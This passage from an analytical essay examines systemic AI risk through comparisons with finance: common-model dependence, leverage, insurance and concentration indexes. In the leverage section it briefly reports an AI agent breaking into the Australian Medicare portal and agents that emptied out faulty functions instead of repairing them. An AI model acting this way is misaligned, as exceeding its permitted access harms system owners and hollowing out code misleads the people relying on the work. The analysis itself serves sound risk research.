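Perrow's theory is difficult to refute, since a system with no accidents so far may always have one tomorrow. Other researchers have pointed to organisations, such as air traffic control, that run complex, fast-moving operations for long periods with few disasters. The theory also does not show that AI systems in general are bound to have accidents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone applying it to a particular use of AI has to explain which interactions would matter. An assistant that drafts letters for a person to read before posting is loosely coupled. Agents that buy and sell from one another within seconds are much closer to the kind of system Perrow had in mind.

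### When many firms rely on the same AI

If an AI provider's service stops, all its customers lose it at once, much as CrowdStrike's customers lost the use of their computers. A service that keeps running can also make the same mistake for every customer, which is harder to notice. Loan officers misjudge applicants in different ways, so someone wrongly rejected by one bank can try another. If a hundred banks use the same model, all of them may wrongly reject the same person.

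Buying from several providers helps only if their models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would agree by chance only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, as did larger and more accurate models, even those from different companies. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because good models will also be marked wrong together on questions whose official answer is wrong.

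Suppose a hospital uses one model to check prescriptions and a second to check the first, and each misses 10% of dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of the errors get past both. If the second model misses half of what the first misses, 5% get through, five times as many as the hospital would expect if it assumed independence. Anthropic's use of one of its own models to review the others has the same weakness.

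Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, expect finance to rely on a few large AI suppliers, because supplying AI requires computing power, skilled staff and data that small competitors struggle to obtain. They worry that regulators will use the same AI as the banks they supervise, and may then notice a shared weakness only after a crisis has begun. They recommend that authorities run several systems from different suppliers, trained on different data. They argue their case without measuring the risk, and the evidence on shared errors suggests that using different suppliers may not be enough on its own.

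Agents can also spread trouble by reacting to one another. If 100 trading agents all sell when a share price has fallen by 5%, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.1 percentage points, the fall grows to 15%, even though every agent did what its owner wanted. If only ten of them sold at 5% and the others waited for a fall of 8%, the decline would stop at 6%. Human traders can also sell in a panic, but they seldom all follow the same rule at the same moment.

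### What models of AI agents in finance suggest

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, analyse common dependence and contagion among AI agents. Both economists work in the US Federal Reserve System, but they write in a personal capacity and call the work preliminary. Their results come from mathematical proofs and computer simulations. They chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms and did not fit them to data from real agents, so the results do not show how likely a crisis is.

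They find that a shared model creates a minimum level of risk that remains however many agents there are. A standard formula shows why. Let each of *N* agents have losses with a variance of 1 (variance measures how widely a quantity swings around its average), and let *ρ* be the correlation between any two agents' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they move in step. The variance of the average loss is

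*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*.

With no correlation, spreading the work over 1,000 agents reduces the variance from 1 to 0.001. With a correlation of 0.2, ten agents reduce it to 0.28 and 1,000 agents to just over 0.2, and adding more agents can't bring it below 0.2.

Contagion depends on a threshold, measured by how many further failures each failing agent causes on average. If that number is 0.5, one failure leads to an average of two in total, counting the first. At 0.9 the total is ten, and once the number reaches one, the failures may spread through the whole group. Nagaraj and Lee find that dividing agents into separate groups, or making them different enough that one attack doesn't work on all of them, can limit contagion. But if agents can also persuade one another to do harmful things, cutting the technical links between them may not be enough.

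An accident such as a bad update happens at a random moment, while an attacker chooses the moment and the target. If an attack costs the same however many users a model has, a widely used model is an attractive target. An attack that costs $1 million to develop and earns $1,000 from each agent loses money against 500 agents but makes a $4 million profit against 5,000. Each firm also has too little reason to invest in prevention, because much of the benefit goes to other firms that its failure would have harmed.

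Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot remove the shared risk, and that the remedy is to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. For irreversible harm, this follows partly from their assumption that no review can intercept the harmful action. Real institutions can sometimes intercept one. For example, a bank may hold a large payment for a day so that somebody can cancel it, which slows the payment but makes an otherwise irreversible action reversible. Their conclusion is most convincing where such a delay is impossible, or where firms have removed it to let their agents work faster.

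AI could also cause a financial crisis even if no model failed and nobody misused one, so safeguards on AI models would not reduce this risk. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing to pay for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system. Reuters reported, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that the largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year, and that the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips. If AI earned much less than investors expect, the bondholders would lose money, and so might their own lenders. *The Physics of Financial Networks* (Bardoscia, Barucca and colleagues, 2021) describes this indirect effect for assets in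 general. Opaque financing would make the problem worse, because lenders who cannot tell who has lost money may refuse to lend to anybody, as they did in 2008.

### How one actor could set off a systemic event

Haldane pointed out that many networks, including the internet and some payment systems, have a few hubs with very many links. Random failures mostly hit points with few links, so such a network can look sturdy for years, but an attack on a hub may stop the whole network. An actor's reach is therefore most dangerous when it includes a hub, as it already does for those who control widely used AI models.

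A small group could use AI to get into a particular well-defended hub, or to attack so many targets that it hits one by chance. The hacker who spent about $5,000 on AI in the autumn of 2026 attacked some 1,200 websites and got into about 8% of them. As an invented example, say one in 100 of those sites belonged to a supplier that many others relied on. If the suppliers were no better defended than the rest, he could have expected to get into about one. If better defences cut his success rate against them to 1%, he would have needed about eight such campaigns to expect the same result, at a total cost of roughly $42,000. An attacker who tries enough targets may therefore reach a hub without much skill and without looking for one.

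A failure can reach a hub without becoming systemic. The attack on Optimizely, which was a hub, did not stop any service that a whole society needs. People could do without many of the infected sites for a day, or use a competitor's instead, and the cleanup took only hours. When a failing institution has no substitute, governments may step in, as the US deposit insurer did for the creditors of Continental Illinois.

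The attacker's aims probably limited the damage as well. A thief who copies card numbers needs the shops to stay open, and does better if nobody notices. Someone who wanted chaos could have used the same access to make the pages unusable or to publish false news on the BBC and CNN sites. Bales suggests that such different harms could make one another worse, though he argues only that this is plausible. A day without card payments might cause little alarm, but many people would rush to withdraw their savings if a trusted news site also appeared to report that the banks had run out of money.

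An outage that hits many organizations at once can last longer because they depend on the same people to repair it. The firms that remove intruders from company networks were already turning some customers away in late 2026. If 100 victims call them over a year, each gets help within days, but if all 100 call on the same morning, the last may wait for weeks. Even if the attack did equal damage to every victim on the first day, it ends up doing far more to those who wait longest.

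## Does the idea of leverage help?

In the example of the chain of banks lending to one another, how much of the loss each bank passed on depended on its own capital. Financial leverage measures how small that capital is relative to the bank's assets. People also say that AI gives its users leverage, and if the two kinds were alike, governments could adapt bank rules to AI. They are alike in some ways, but "leverage" has three meanings that are easy to confuse.

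### Three meanings of the word

In mechanics, leverage means getting a large effect from a small effort. A lever with one arm ten times as long as the other lets someone lift ten times as much as they could unaided. An engineer who directs dozens of AI agents has leverage in this sense, but "reach" and "force multiplier" already express the same idea.

In bargaining, leverage is the ability to withhold something the other side needs. Workers have leverage because they can strike. AI that can do their jobs removes that leverage and the check it places on leaders.

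Whether AI increases leverage depends on which kind of leverage is meant and whose it is. If an executive borrows money for chips and replaces 1,000 employees with AI agents, the executive gains mechanical leverage, the borrowing raises the company's financial leverage, and the employees lose bargaining leverage.

Specialists also use "leverage" loosely. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes the US economy as increasingly a "highly leveraged bet" on advanced AI. As evidence, it cites that AI investment drives much of the country's growth and that AI-related companies account for about three quarters of S&P 500 returns since ChatGPT appeared. Those figures show dependence on AI, which can exist without any borrowing.

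### How borrowing magnifies losses

Financial leverage is a ratio:

leverage = assets / equity.

Equity is the owner's capital, or what would remain after repaying all debts. An investor who puts in $5 million and borrows $95 million to buy bonds has leverage of 20. If the bonds lose 5% of their value, they are worth just enough to repay the loan, and the investor's capital is gone. If they lose 8%, the investor still loses only $5 million and the lender loses the other $3 million. A 5% rise would double the investor's money. Ignoring interest, the percentage change in equity is the percentage change in assets multiplied by the leverage.

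An investor who borrows must cover the interest before making a profit. Suppose an investor has $10 and borrows $90 at 5%. If the assets grow by 4%, they are worth $104, but the debt is now $94.50, so the investor has $9.50 left and has lost 50 cents even though the assets gained value. Leverage also multiplies when one leveraged fund invests in another, as Ivanenko points out in *On the Nature of Financial Leverage*. If both funds have leverage of ten, a 1% fall in the second fund's assets can wipe out the first fund's owners. In some investments built on risky American mortgages, the combined leverage reached the thousands.

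When assets lose value, lenders usually make a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, before the owner's capital runs out. Suppose the lenders in the first example cap leverage at 20. After a fall of only 2%, the investor has $98 million of bonds and $3 million of capital, so leverage is almost 33. Without new capital, the investor has to sell $38 million of the bonds, nearly two fifths of the total, to get back to 20. If many investors are in the same position, their sales push prices down and set off more margin calls.

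Geanakoplos (2010), in *Managing The Leverage Cycle*, argues that leverage repeatedly builds up and then collapses. In calm times lenders ask for little collateral, so the most optimistic buyers can borrow more and bid prices up. Then bad news makes the future hard to judge, lenders demand much more collateral, and the optimists have to sell to people who value the assets less. In 2006, buyers had put up about $150 billion of their own money for $2.5 trillion of the mortgage securities that later turned bad, so the ratio of the securities' price to the buyers' own money was about 16. After the crash the average ratio fell below 1.2, which meant buyers had to pay more than four fifths of the price in cash. Geanakoplos also observes that leverage lets a small group buy a huge amount of assets, and this is the closest parallel to the way AI amplifies the reach of a few actors.

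Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that nearly defaulted in 1998, shows how quickly the ratio can change. The main account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (President's Working Group on Financial Markets, 1999). The fund earned its investors about 40% in both 1995 and 1996 and nearly 20% in 1997. It then returned $2.7 billion to them without reducing the size of its investments. The table divides $125 billion, the fund's approximate assets at the end of August 1998, by its capital on four dates. The earlier ratios are approximate because they assume the assets did not change.

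| Date | Capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1997, before the repayment | $7.5 billion | about 17 |
| 1 January 1998 | $4.8 billion | about 26 |
| 31 July 1998 | $4.1 billion | about 30 |
| 31 August 1998 | $2.3 billion | about 54 |

In August Russia devalued the rouble and suspended payments on some of its debt, and investors around the world moved their money into the safest assets. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month, which was about 1.4% of its assets but 44% of its capital. Its leverage nearly doubled because its capital had shrunk. Lenders demanded as much collateral as they could get, and the fund's investments were too large to sell quickly. By 23 September the fund could have defaulted within hours, and that day fourteen financial firms agreed to invest about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of it. By the fund's estimate, a default would have cost its 17 largest trading partners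 between $3 billion and $5 billion.

### What carries over to AI

AI, like leverage, magnifies errors as well as successes. One poor instruction from Sumner, for example, led his agents to empty out Bun's faulty functions instead of repairing them. But leverage multiplies gains and losses by the same number, while AI can magnify them by different amounts. A useful program is delayed while people decide what it should do and check that it works, but a destructive command can take effect immediately.

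An actor can also cause losses far greater than anything it stands to lose. Suppose a company with $1 billion of capital could give its AI agents a task that earns $50 million in 99 years out of 100 and does $20 billion of damage in the other. Since the company cannot lose more than its capital, it gains about $40 million a year on average, while society as a whole loses about $150 million. A highly leveraged investor has the same reason to gamble, but the lenders who would bear the extra loss have agreed to the risk and charge interest for it, whereas people harmed by someone else's AI agent usually haven't agreed to the risk.

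Danger can also build up unseen in good times. Banks lent to Long-Term Capital without asking many questions, partly because of its record. Similarly, a company may stop checking its agents' work after a few years without an accident, but those years are weak evidence of safety. A system with a 1% yearly chance of disaster gets through ten years safely 90% of the time, and one with a 0.1% chance does so 99% of the time, so ten safe years are almost as likely with the first system even though it is ten times as dangerous.

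### The brakes that AI lacks

A borrower needs a lender who agrees to provide the money and has a reason to watch how it is used, whereas someone can download an open-weight model without anyone's agreement. A company that rents out AI can monitor its customers and close their accounts, but it may lose little if one of them harms strangers.

In practice, lenders can be poor monitors too. Long-Term Capital dealt with about 75 firms in one kind of secured lending and about 50 in privately negotiated contracts. Each firm could see its own dealings with the fund, and most held collateral against what the fund currently owed them, but the President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that none had effectively monitored the fund's activities as a whole. *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that market regulators also had limited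 ability to spot the kind of systemic risk the fund posed.

Margin calls force losing investors to cut back, though often in a damaging rush. AI users face no such demand after their first mistakes. OpenAI took almost two months even to record its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal. But AI users in trouble don't have to sell anything, so they don't cause losses for one another the way leveraged investors do.

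Finance also has market prices. Long-Term Capital valued its investments at current prices, so its managers knew they were in trouble well before the money ran out. There is no market price for the chance that a widely used model has a hidden flaw. The share price of an AI company reflects the profits investors expect, which leave out most of the harm the company might do to strangers.

There is also no agreed measure of how exposed an AI user is. A ratio might compare what people can do with AI to what they can do without it, but that ratio depends on the task. Among the GitHub developers that Demirer and colleagues studied, AI increased the number of lines of code far more than the number of finished releases.

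Even in finance, the leverage ratio is a poor guide to danger. Archegos, Bill Hwang's private investment firm, collapsed in March 2021. According to Fortune (2022), prosecutors said that in one year Hwang's wealth had grown from $1.5 billion to over $35 billion and the firm's portfolio from $10 billion to $160 billion. At its peak, the portfolio was therefore less than five times his wealth, a far lower ratio than Long-Term Capital's. But Archegos had bet on a handful of shares whose prices Hwang was manipulating, while about 80% of the positions on Long-Term Capital's balance sheet were in the government bonds of seven rich countries.

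When Archegos could not meet its margin calls, more than $100 billion of apparent market value disappeared within days, according to Institutional Investor. A review for Credit Suisse's board by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2021) found that the bank alone lost about $5.5 billion. Hwang had gained this much reach partly by lying to each lender about what he owned. When a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison in 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York said he had defrauded at least nine investment banks.

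The most important difference may be that a leveraged investor who fails loses the capital that made his reach possible. Long-Term Capital's original owners, for example, were left with a tenth of the fund. An attacker who spends $4 on AI per attempt has no debt to repay, so he can fail a thousand times and carry on.

### A model of "cognitive debt"

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, treats reliance on AI as a form of leverage and builds a mathematical model of it. Cognitive capital, *K*, is people's ability to reason and check things without AI. Cognitive debt, *B*, is the stock of work they have done with AI and could not reproduce, check or correct on their own. The leverage ratio is

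Ω = *B* / *K*.

This ratio is debt divided by capital rather than assets divided by equity. For a bank, the two ratios differ by one because its assets equal its debt plus its equity. A bank with assets of 20 times its equity has 19 dollars of debt for each dollar of equity. The ratios cannot be converted this way for cognitive debt, because skills and unchecked work have no common unit.

In the model, people build up capital by working things out for themselves and add to their debt when AI does the reasoning. Debt also grows by itself, because gaps in understanding make later gaps harder to close. In Meng's simulations, debt grows by 10% a period while unused skills fade by 4%. At those rates, before any learning or new debt, the ratio of debt to capital would double in about five periods. As long as nothing goes wrong, people worry less about AI failing and rely on it more.

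The chance of a crisis in a given period is

1 − e^(−*cM*Ω^*γ*),

where *c* and *γ* are constants and *M* measures the concentration of the market for AI systems. *M* is 1 if one supplier has the whole market and 0.25 if four share it equally. The table shows the chance of a crisis with *c* at 0.1 and *γ* at 2, values chosen only for illustration.

| Leverage ratio | Four equal suppliers | One supplier |
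|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 9.5% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 33% |

A crisis also does more damage when leverage is higher. Meng assumes that society can catch errors up to a limit that depends on its cognitive capital, and that only errors beyond this limit do harm. If the limit and the capital are both 1, and a crisis produces errors equal to twice the debt, the damage is 1 at a leverage ratio of 1 and 3 at a ratio of 2. With four suppliers, doubling the ratio raises the expected loss more than elevenfold, from about 0.025 to 0.29. Meng's formal result, that losses accelerate as leverage rises, applies only near the point where society can no longer catch all the errors.

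Many of these results follow from the assumptions. Meng assumes, rather than derives, that leverage and concentration make crises more likely. Part of this assumption cannot hold at every level of leverage, because it requires the chance of a crisis both to rise without slowing and to level off at 100%. Complacency grows because Meng assumes that people judge the risk only by how often crises have happened. Meng acknowledges that people who understood the whole system would not necessarily grow complacent.

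The model has not been fitted to data. Meng cites an experiment in which consultants who used AI did worse than those who didn't on problems beyond the AI's abilities. The result is consistent with the theory, but it shows people trusting AI too much on one occasion rather than losing skills over years. Meng calls it "an open question" whether the long-run harm is large.

The model also differs from the leverage cycle in that a crisis may not correct excessive reliance on AI the way it corrects excessive borrowing. Margin calls force investors to reduce their borrowing, but workers who still have to meet their targets may respond to AI's failures by using even more AI. Meng finds that this happens when the pressure to produce outweighs the value of rebuilding skills, and that later crises are then at least as severe.

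However, Meng's ratio measures a society's reliance on AI, not the power of any one person. A country of office workers who cannot check their AI's output would have a high ratio even if nobody in it were powerful. The ratio would be low for a programmer who understands everything a thousand agents do, although that person would have enormous reach. Reliance and individual power are still related, because a society that can no longer check AI's work would be slower to notice a powerful person's mistake or deception.

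### What could play the part of bank capital?

Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of capital relative to their assets, counting risky assets more heavily. Without that weighting, a 5% minimum would limit leverage, the ratio of assets to capital, to 20. The capital absorbs losses before they reach anyone else, gives the owners something to lose, and restricts how much the bank can take on. AI would probably need a different tool for each of these purposes.

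Meng suggests a "cognitive reserve", a minimum level of unaided skill for a given amount of cognitive debt. Unaided skill is partly measurable. For example, a hospital could have its pharmacists check prescriptions without AI for a day and count the errors they miss. This test would show how well the hospital could cope if its AI failed, but it would not restrain a powerful user.

An insurer comes closer to filling the role of the missing lender, because its own money is at risk and so it has a reason to inspect its customers. Suppose the law required the company in the earlier example to insure fully against the $20 billion disaster. An accurate premium would be at least $200 million a year, four times what the task earns, so the company would have to make the task safer or give it up.

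Insurers are far from being able to set accurate premiums. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies written without AI in mind, which neither charge for the risk nor exclude it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. Past claims don't predict future ones well, because the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. And since three suppliers account for over 80% of business use of AI models, one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

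Trout and colleagues propose that insurers set premiums partly by testing each customer's system, and that they keep monitoring it. They think insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover per customer by 2030. Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance and many of the co-authors work for insurers or brokers, so they have an interest in this market growing. But they acknowledge that insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, and that private insurers alone could not cover catastrophes much beyond the low tens of billions of dollars.

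Insurance can also go through its own cycle of underpricing and withdrawal. Before September 2001, insurers covered terrorism without charging properly for it. After the attacks they rushed to exclude it, and airlines and builders whose loans required the cover had to stop work until governments stepped in. If insurers withdrew AI cover in the same way after a disaster, businesses might have to switch off many harmless systems along with the dangerous ones.

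Nuclear power offers a model for losses that no single company can pay. In the United States, insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from an accident, the nuclear industry covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. If AI had the same arrangement, a $100 billion disaster would cost insurers and the industry $13.5 billion and the public $86.5 billion. The industry's share matters most because companies that must pay for each other's accidents have a reason to watch each other. Trout and colleagues also consider strict liability, under which a company pays for certain catastrophic harms even if it was not careless. But without insurance or help from the industry, a company still cannot pay more than it has.

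Catastrophe bonds could put something like a market price on the risk. Their buyers lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens, so the interest they demand is a rough public estimate of the risk. But investors know much less about AI systems than the developers do, so they would need an expensive outside assessment to make that estimate informative.

None of this restrains people who do not buy insurance and have no assets to lose. The closest equivalent to a limit on a bank's size would be a limit on what one person can command, such as a rule that nobody may run more than 10,000 agents without a second person's approval. But the number of agents would be a poor measure of what someone can command, because one fast agent with a strong model may do more than a hundred slow ones with a weak model. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets warned of a similar problem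 with a uniform capital rule for funds, which might push managers into riskier investments or ones kept off the balance sheet.

Computing power is easier to measure, at least in large data centres. But a user could divide the work among several suppliers, as Hwang divided his trading among banks, so that each supplier saw only a small part of it. A shared register could show the total, but it would reduce customers' privacy and would not cover anyone who runs open-weight models on their own machines.

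For companies, regulators may do better with a sum of money than with a ratio. They could estimate the worst damage a company might plausibly cause and subtract what its capital and insurance would pay. In the earlier example, that leaves $19 billion uncovered. Such estimates would be rough, but they would show whose mistakes the public would have to pay for. For a hacker with a $5,000 AI bill, nearly all of the damage would be uncovered, and no rule can make him hold capital.

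## Do measures of concentration help?

Regulators who want to limit how much computing power or business one company controls first have to measure it. Competition authorities already use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index to judge mergers. It measures concentration, the extent to which a few firms hold a quantity such as sales or chips. The index is a reasonable guide to how many customers one supplier's failure would affect, but a poor guide to what a powerful person could do and a misleading guide to the danger from small groups.

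### How the index works

The index is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. For *n* firms with shares *s*₁ to *s*ₙ,

index = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) works through the first case in the table, ten equal firms.

| Market | Calculation | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Ten firms with 10% each | 10 × 10² | 1,000 |
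| Four firms with 25% each | 4 × 25² | 2,500 |
| One firm with 70%, three with 10% each | 70² + 3 × 10² | 5,200 |
| One firm with everything | 100² | 10,000 |

Four equal firms score 2,500 on the index. If one firm has a 70% share and the other three have 10% each, the score rises to 5,200, because squaring the shares gives large ones extra weight. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal firms that would produce it, which is about 1.9 for a score of 5,200.

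According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, US authorities generally consider a market moderately concentrated if its index is between 1,000 and 1,800, and highly concentrated if it is above 1,800. *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that the upper threshold was 2,500 from 2010 until 2023. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that the index for paid access to language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and calls the market moderately concentrated. That label fits the old threshold, but under the current one the market is still highly concentrated.

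The index was not designed for systemic risk, but it has a direct connection to it. Suppose each supplier has a probability *p* of failing in a given year, independently of the others, and harm grows with the square of the share of customers who lose service. If harm is 1 when everybody loses service at once, the average harm is

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) × *H*,

where *H* is the index divided by 10,000. With *p* at 1%, the average harm is about 0.0011 for ten equal suppliers and 0.01 for a single one, about nine times as much, although the average number of customers who lose service is the same. The index therefore measures the danger of common dependence quite well, as long as the suppliers really do fail independently.

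### Computing power, models and chips in 2026

The table gives the index for several quantities in AI. Figures marked "at least" include only the largest firms, so the true values are somewhat higher.

| Quantity | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by owner, end of 2025 | Google, about 25% | at least 1,150 |
| Text processed through OpenRouter, by model provider, July 2026 | 19% | about 1,150 |
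| Users of AI assistants, May 2026 | ChatGPT, 46% | at least 3,000 |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September 2026 | ChatGPT, over 81% | at least 6,500 |
| Computing power of AI chips, by maker | Nvidia, over 60% | at least 3,600 |
| Value of AI chips sold, early 2026 | Nvidia, 83% | at least 6,900 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |

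The ownership figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which also estimates that all Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The index would be about 1,150 if the other four had equal shares of their combined 46%, and higher if their shares were unequal.

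The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, which Epoch AI counts as belonging to the cloud companies that provide it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's 0.6 million. If these five are treated as the whole market, the index is about 2,200. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that they probably used less than half of the AI chips in operation. If their shares are calculated from its estimate of 16 million chips in operation, the five contribute only about 325 points to the index.

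Both results are correct. The higher one is more relevant to a race between leading developers, and the lower one to whether anyone else can obtain computing power. The lower one could also rise quickly. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies that together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and grow a third faster than the total have about 80% within five years. The index would then be at least 3,200.

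Measures of model use differ even more. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data from OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, and warned that a single platform is not a census. The data leave out people who use the ChatGPT app. Those people are counted in the user shares from the research firm Sensor Tower, which EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution* reports. But a count of users gives the same weight to someone who asks one question a month as to someone who works with AI all day. Counting sessions gives more weight to frequent users, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts ChatGPT far ahead on that measure. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that concentration among developers on OpenRouter is 72%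 higher when measured by dollars spent than by amount of text.

Nvidia's share of chips also depends on the measure. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs) puts it at 83% of sales by value in early 2026, while *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026) puts it at a little over 60% of computing power. Google and Amazon account for most of the rest, and they design many chips for their own data centres. Any single index for "the AI market" therefore depends largely on the choice of what to measure.

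### One supplier behind many competitors

Akimitsu finds that the AI supply chain becomes more concentrated further from the final user. Many companies compete to provide models, but they rely on chips whose memory comes from three firms. TSMC of Taiwan does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

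Ten equal developers score 1,000 even if all ten depend on the same packaging plant. The formula for average harm then gives far too low a figure, because it assumes that developers fail independently, and one accident at the plant would affect all ten. How quickly the harm arrives also depends on what fails. A stoppage at TSMC would leave the chips already in data centres running, so the shortage would build up over months, whereas a failure at a large cloud company could reach its customers within minutes.

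The index also leaves out how long it would take to replace a supplier. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, which gives an index of 9,804. Gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, and if it made up 0.1% and its price rose tenfold, the chip would cost only 0.9% more. The danger is that manufacturers could be unable to get any. China restricted gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

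But other countries could produce gallium again. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina, the raw material for aluminium, and recover almost none of the gallium dissolved in it. They could add equipment to recover it without opening a mine. ASML's concentration index is almost the same as gallium's, but no comparable group of plants could start making its machines. For a country preparing for a cutoff, the number of years needed to find a substitute matters more than the 196-point difference between the two indexes.

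### Who decides, and with which systems

Suppose five companies each have a fifth of a market, so the index is 2,000. If one investor can direct three of them, the effective shares are 60%, 20% and 20%, and the index should be 4,400. Finding such ties requires a map of who owns, funds and supplies whom. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) provides one, built from more than 13,000 public documents and covering about 9,700 organisations. The map omits private deals, and its coverage is best around the 36 model developers the search started from.

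Governments can also connect companies. The index for new frontier models in 2025 was only about 490 when calculated by developer, according to Akimitsu. It was at least 4,000 when calculated by country, because Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68. The figure by developer is the better guide to competition for customers, but the figure by country matters more if a government can order all its developers to do the same thing.

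Market share also doesn't measure how many people have to agree before a company acts. A firm with a quarter of the world's AI computing power adds 625 points to the index whether its chief executive needs the cooperation of thousands of employees or of none. Stead and Hobbs raise the possibility that loyal AI systems could replace boards and senior executives. Power inside the firm could then become far more concentrated while the index stayed the same.

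An index of model use also leaves out unreleased systems, even the strongest, because a model without customers has no market share. If only one company had a model that could find flaws in the world's cryptography, concentration of access to that ability would be 10,000, the maximum, even if many companies competed to sell chatbots. To measure this concentration, outsiders would need to know what the company's best internal model can do, who may use it and how much computing power they can give it, none of which is in sales figures.

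Even in a competitive market, each customer may rely on a single supplier. In the latest month that *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* examined, only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter used two or more models. The rest may not be very dependent on their model, since OpenRouter makes it easy to switch, but switching helps only those who notice that something is wrong.

### When concentration falls and danger rises

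Use of open-weight models has become less concentrated. *State of AI* (2026) reports that two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek accounted for over half of open-model use on OpenRouter in late 2024, and that a year later no model accounted for more than a quarter. A competition authority would welcome this, because customers have more choice and no developer can dictate terms.

The risk of misuse can rise even as the index falls. Suppose only one company offers a model capable of serious harm, and it screens and monitors its 1,000 customers. The index is 10,000. Ten developers then release equally capable open-weight models, each with a tenth of the use, and 100,000 people download them. The index falls to 1,000, but there are now a hundred times as many potential attackers, and nobody can cut off their access.

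The index in this example correctly counts suppliers, but the danger from small groups depends on how many people have a capability and what they want to do with it. People who run a model on their own machines are the hardest to supervise, and they do not appear in OpenRouter's figures. A government that used falling concentration as evidence of falling risk would therefore misjudge the risk from these people most.

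### Are concentrated banking systems safer?

Economists have long disagreed about whether a few large banks are safer than many small ones. One side argues that banks with little competition earn steady profits and avoid risking them. *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Michael Keeley, 1990) found that American banks with more market power held more capital, and attributed part of the rise in bank failures in the 1980s to growing competition. A few large banks may also be easier to supervise.

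On the other side, John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argue in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2005) that banks with market power charge more for loans, which pushes borrowers into riskier projects. Large banks may also take more risks because they expect the government to rescue them.

Concentrated banking systems have survived some crises and collapsed in others. About 9,000 American banks failed between 1930 and 1933, while Canada, which had only about ten large ones, lost none. Iceland's three largest banks, whose assets were several times the size of the country's economy, all collapsed within about a week in October 2008. The Canadian case is weaker evidence for concentration than it looks, because Canadian banks had branches across the country, so a bad harvest in one province could not ruin them. American laws confined many banks to one state or even one office.

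In *Bank concentration, competition, and crises* (2006), Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine compared 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Crises were less likely where the largest banks held more of the market, and also where the law restricted competition less. The second finding suggests that concentration does not protect banks by shielding them from rivals. Boyd, De Nicoló and Abu Jalal (2006) looked at individual banks instead of national crises and found that those in more concentrated markets were closer to failure. The two results are compatible, because a country can have fragile banks that seldom fail together, but they don't show whether concentration is good in general.

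Both mechanisms could exist in AI. A developer with a secure lead can delay a release to run more tests, and one that expects the government to protect it may test less. But economists still disagree after comparing dozens of banking crises, and AI has not yet had a comparable crisis. The banking evidence is a reason to doubt any inference of safety or danger from the index alone.

### Which AI companies would be systemically important?

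After 2008 regulators began to name individual banks instead of relying on the structure of the whole market. Since 2011 the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has published a list of about 30 global systemically important banks. These banks must hold extra capital, from 1% to 3.5% of their risk-weighted assets, and prepare plans for their own orderly failure.

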